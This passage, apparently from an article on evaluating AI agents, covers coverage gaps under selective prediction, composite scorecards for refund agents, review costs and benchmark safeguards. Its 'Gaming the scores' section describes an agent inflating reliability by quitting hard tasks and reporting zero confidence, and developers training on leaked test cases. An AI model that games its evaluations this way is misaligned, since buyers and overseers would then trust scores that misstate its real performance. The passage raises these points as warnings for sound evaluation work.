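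*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) claims that, under one error limit, a group with a higher error rate will always get lower coverage. That is true only if confidence separates errors from successes equally well in both groups. For example, one group might have a 20% error rate, with all its errors getting the lowest confidence scores, while another has a 10% error rate, with the same spread of scores for errors and successes. Under a 5% limit, the agent could handle 84% of the first group's requests and none of the second's.

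The rest of the gap depends on the method:

- **Translation.** Among requests that a model got right in both languages, it handled the English version more often by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. Translating requests into English first cut this to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, although English stayed ahead when each language had its own cutoff.
- **Recalibration.** Recalibrating keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't raise coverage at a given error rate. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, found that models held to their English error rate could answer only 7.6% of exam questions in 16 African languages, with or without recalibration.
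- **A different confidence score.** Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, found that one score produced coverage gaps 2.5 to 5.5 times as large as another when models classified pictures of birds. The more even score also led to more errors overall.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that letting a model abstain can widen the accuracy gap between groups even as average accuracy rises. But abstaining worked well for models that were already equally accurate on every group.

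Uneven abstention also distorts any statistic calculated from the remaining answers. In *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed voters' race from their names. It labelled only half of them and answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. Its labels overstated the true 4.3-year age gap between white and Black voters by 6.0 years. A company should therefore report coverage for each group at the cutoff it uses.

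### Three agents on one scorecard

A shop that wants an agent to decide refund requests might test three. For each agent, the impact ratio compares approval rates for identical requests from different groups.

| | pass@1 | pass^5 | Impact ratio | Brier score | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.16 | $0.20 |
| Agent B | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.18 | $0.45 |
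| Agent C | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.21 | $0.50 |

B beats C on every measure, so the shop can drop C. A is more accurate and cheaper than B and has a better Brier score, while B is more stable and treats groups more evenly. The shop can choose between them by setting minimums, by weighing the trade-offs directly or by combining the measures into one score.

**Minimum thresholds.** If the shop requires an impact ratio of at least 0.80, it rules out A and picks B. This rule is easy to explain and stops a low price from making up for unequal treatment. But a small change near the threshold can decide the result. If A approved 39 of 100 requests from one group and 50 of 100 from another, one more approval in the first group would raise its ratio from 0.78 to 0.80.

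The shop can't be sure that B passes either. With approval rates of about 50%, the shop would need around 500 requests per group to keep the 95% interval around B's 0.91 above 0.80. It would need fewer with matched sets. Combining several thresholds can also rule out every agent. None of the three would qualify if the shop required a pass^5 of at least 0.50 and a cost per success of at most $0.40.

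A and B are both on the Pareto frontier, so the shop has to decide what it would give up. A's Brier score only equals its baseline of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so A's confidence may be worthless. B's score of 0.18 is slightly better than its baseline of 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19. A's Brier score is better than B's because A is more accurate, so it shouldn't count as a separate advantage.

A's pass^5 is close to 0.33, the lowest value possible with a pass@1 of 0.80, so its failures must be spread almost evenly across all kinds of request. Voting works well on failures like these. With up to three votes, A would reach a pass@1 of about 0.90 and a pass^5 of about 0.58, for about $0.41 per success. That would make A nearly as stable as B, more accurate and slightly cheaper, but its impact ratio could fall even further below 0.80. The shop therefore has to choose between fixing A's bias and accepting more mistakes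 and a slightly higher cost from B, which is fairer.

**A weighted score.** To combine the measures, the shop has to put them on one scale where higher is better. It could use 1 minus the Brier score, and 1 minus the cost per success in dollars:

| | pass@1 | pass^5 | Impact ratio | 1 − Brier | 1 − cost | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.714 |
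| Agent B | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.724 |
| Agent C | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.684 |

B wins when each measure has a weight of 20%. If the shop raises the weight on cost to 25% and lowers the weight on pass^5 to 15%, A wins by 0.737 to 0.722. Moving just over two percentage points of weight from pass^5 to cost is enough to put A ahead. Few people could say whether cost deserves a weight of 20% or 23%, so the score is more precise than the shop's judgment about the weights.

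The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of weights. Another common method scores the best agent on each measure 1 and the worst 0, with the others in between. With equal weights, B then beats A by 0.63 to 0.60. But if the shop removes C and recalculates, A beats B by 0.60 to 0.40. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on whether C is included, even though nobody would choose C. Fixed scales, like the one in the table, avoid this problem.

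Weights matter less when the same agents lead on every measure. *StoreBench* (2026) tests agents that run an online shop, and gives business results a weight of 70%, reliability 20% and continuity 10%. Changing the first two weights to 50% and 40% left the top four models in the same order, because each was ahead of the next on both business results and reliability. Further down, GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash because it was more reliable, though it earned less. Moving about 11 points of weight from business results to reliability is enough to swap them. Publishing the size of this shift next to a ranking would help buyers judge how far to trust the order.

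### How published composites combine the measures

The overall reliability score that Rabanser and colleagues calculate is a plain average:

reliability = (stability + robustness + predictability) / 3

Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. In their example, an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They instead treat any drop in safety as violating a hard constraint.

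Keeping safety separate doesn't fully solve this, because the safety score is itself an average:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a severe one. The agent in the example would score 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and so would an agent with minor violations on 4% of its tasks. A buyer needs the number of severe violations as well as the score.

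The overall reliability score can leave out a lot about how an agent performs. Claude 3 Haiku failed about four in five of the τ-bench tasks and broke a rule on 64% of them, yet its overall reliability is 0.70, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.2. Nearly all of that difference comes from predictability, where Haiku scored 0.38 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.70. Since the two models seem to have been about equally confident, GPT-5.2's lead in predictability mostly reflects its higher accuracy. The overall score is meant to be independent of accuracy, but accuracy still affects it through the Brier score.

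A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, praised the framework but objected to its equal weights. A bank would care far more about harmful errors than about varying costs, and the reviewer found no guidance on how such a user should change the weights. The reviewer also asked whether some measures overlap, which would make the average count the same quality twice.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that their choices are subjective, but answer that users can change the weights, drop measures that don't suit their work and look at the separate scores. This is a fair defence of publishing the separate scores, but it leaves users with the hard task of choosing the weights. The scorecard example suggests that they could easily reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

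Morla and colleagues combine less. AgentFairBench has a composite for each type of decision:

score = 1 − (flip rate + score spread + selection-rate gap) / 3

The spread is a share of the full scale, and a higher score means less disparity. The researchers always report the three components as well. They don't average scores across hiring, lending and medical triage because the harms aren't comparable. An average would let fair hiring decisions offset unfair decisions about emergency patients.

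A composite score can also include minimums. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) rates language models' work in finance from 0 to 5 on seven qualities. For high-stakes work, it recommends a weighted average of at least 4.0 with no quality below 3. Without that minimum, a system that scored 5 on six qualities and 0 on the seventh would pass, because its average under equal weights would be 4.3.

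The same framework lists ways to choose weights with less guesswork. The most rigorous, according to the framework, is to record which outputs human reviewers accept and estimate how much each quality affected their decisions. The resulting weights would reflect the reviewers' blind spots as well as their judgment. A reviewer who checks one application at a time can't see an impact ratio, so this method might give bias almost no weight.

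### Reviewed and unattended agents

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, but a wrong refund from an unattended agent goes straight to the customer.

The scorecard shows how this can change the choice. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 requests. A review costs $0.50, having staff handle a request costs $5, and a wrong decision that nobody catches costs $30. A's scores fit an agent that always succeeds on 8% of requests and succeeds 78% of the time on the rest. B's scores fit an agent that always succeeds on 60% of requests and succeeds 35% of the time on the rest.

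| Arrangement | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review every decision and redo the wrong ones | $1,660 | $2,133 |
| The agent decides everything without review | $6,160 | $8,133 |
| The agent decides only the requests it always gets right, and staff handle the rest | $4,613 | $2,200 |

If a reviewer checks the agent's work, A is the better choice because it is more accurate and cheaper, and its instability does little harm. If the shop lets the agent handle every request without review, A is still cheaper because it makes fewer mistakes. B's stability is an advantage only when the shop uses stability to decide which requests to automate, since B can then handle 600 requests unattended, compared with only 80 for A.

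Reviewing A's work is the cheapest option as long as a review costs less than $1.04, or about two minutes at $30 an hour. Above that, the shop should use B unattended on the 600 requests. Both results assume that reviewers catch every mistake and that the shop can recognise the safe requests in advance. Review is also much better at catching errors than bias, because a reviewer who sees a plausible refusal cannot tell that the same request would have succeeded under another name.

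Reviewing only the low-confidence cases is a compromise, and agents with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the agent had to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Cases where the agent's confidence was below a cutoff would go to a clinician. The researchers used half the cases to find the cheapest cutoff that met a reliability target, and the other half to check that it worked.

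GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Those shares are high for a gain of about three points, partly because the researchers aimed for 81% when choosing the cutoff, to leave a margin. Picking cases at random would have meant reviewing nearly half of them for either model, so using Sonnet 5's confidence to pick them saved roughly twice as much review as using GPT-5.4's.

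No clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no cutoff could bring the combined success rate above 90%. A hospital would have to measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on these figures.

### Gaming the scores

Once buyers use a score, developers have a reason to raise it without improving the agent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this could happen to their own measures. An agent could always solve one easy task out of 26, give up immediately on the other 25 and report 0% confidence on them. Its outcomes, steps and costs would never vary, its Brier score would be close to 0, and rewording the easy task would probably do no harm. Its overall reliability would be close to the maximum of 1.00, even though its accuracy would be only 4%.

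Random variation lowers the AgentFairBench composite score as much as bias does. In the hiring tests, random variation alone explained Claude Haiku's spread of 11.55 points out of 100, while Llama 3.1 8B's spread was only 1.23 points at a temperature of 0. That difference puts Haiku 0.034 behind Llama in the composite. A developer could therefore improve an agent's fairness score just by lowering the temperature.

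Morla and colleagues protect their benchmark against developers who train on the test cases. They keep some cases private and publish a digital fingerprint of each one, so outsiders can check that nobody has swapped the cases since. The private cases also contain a secret-looking marker, and a model that reproduces it without access to those cases has probably seen leaked copies. The leaderboard separates scores that developers reported themselves from those that the maintainers verified by rerunning the private cases. Every score in the paper is self-reported, including the researchers' own. A buyer can get similar protection by testing agents on its own private tasks and changing those tasks from time to time.

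### Numerical requirements

Some industries set numerical limits on failure. US aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues want companies to set similar minimum standards for agents before letting them work unattended, but they don't propose figures. In hiring, the four-fifths rule is only a guideline, and New York City's disclosure law sets no minimum impact ratio. Both predate today's agents and cover only employment, so a buyer in another field needs to check that field's rules.

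A limit on rare errors is useful only if someone can test it. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors happen in fewer than one run in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 runs with none. Those runs would cost about $2,400 at $0.079 each, which is what GPT-5.6-sol cost per run on ThinkingBox. If one severe error occurred, the company would have to start again with a larger test.
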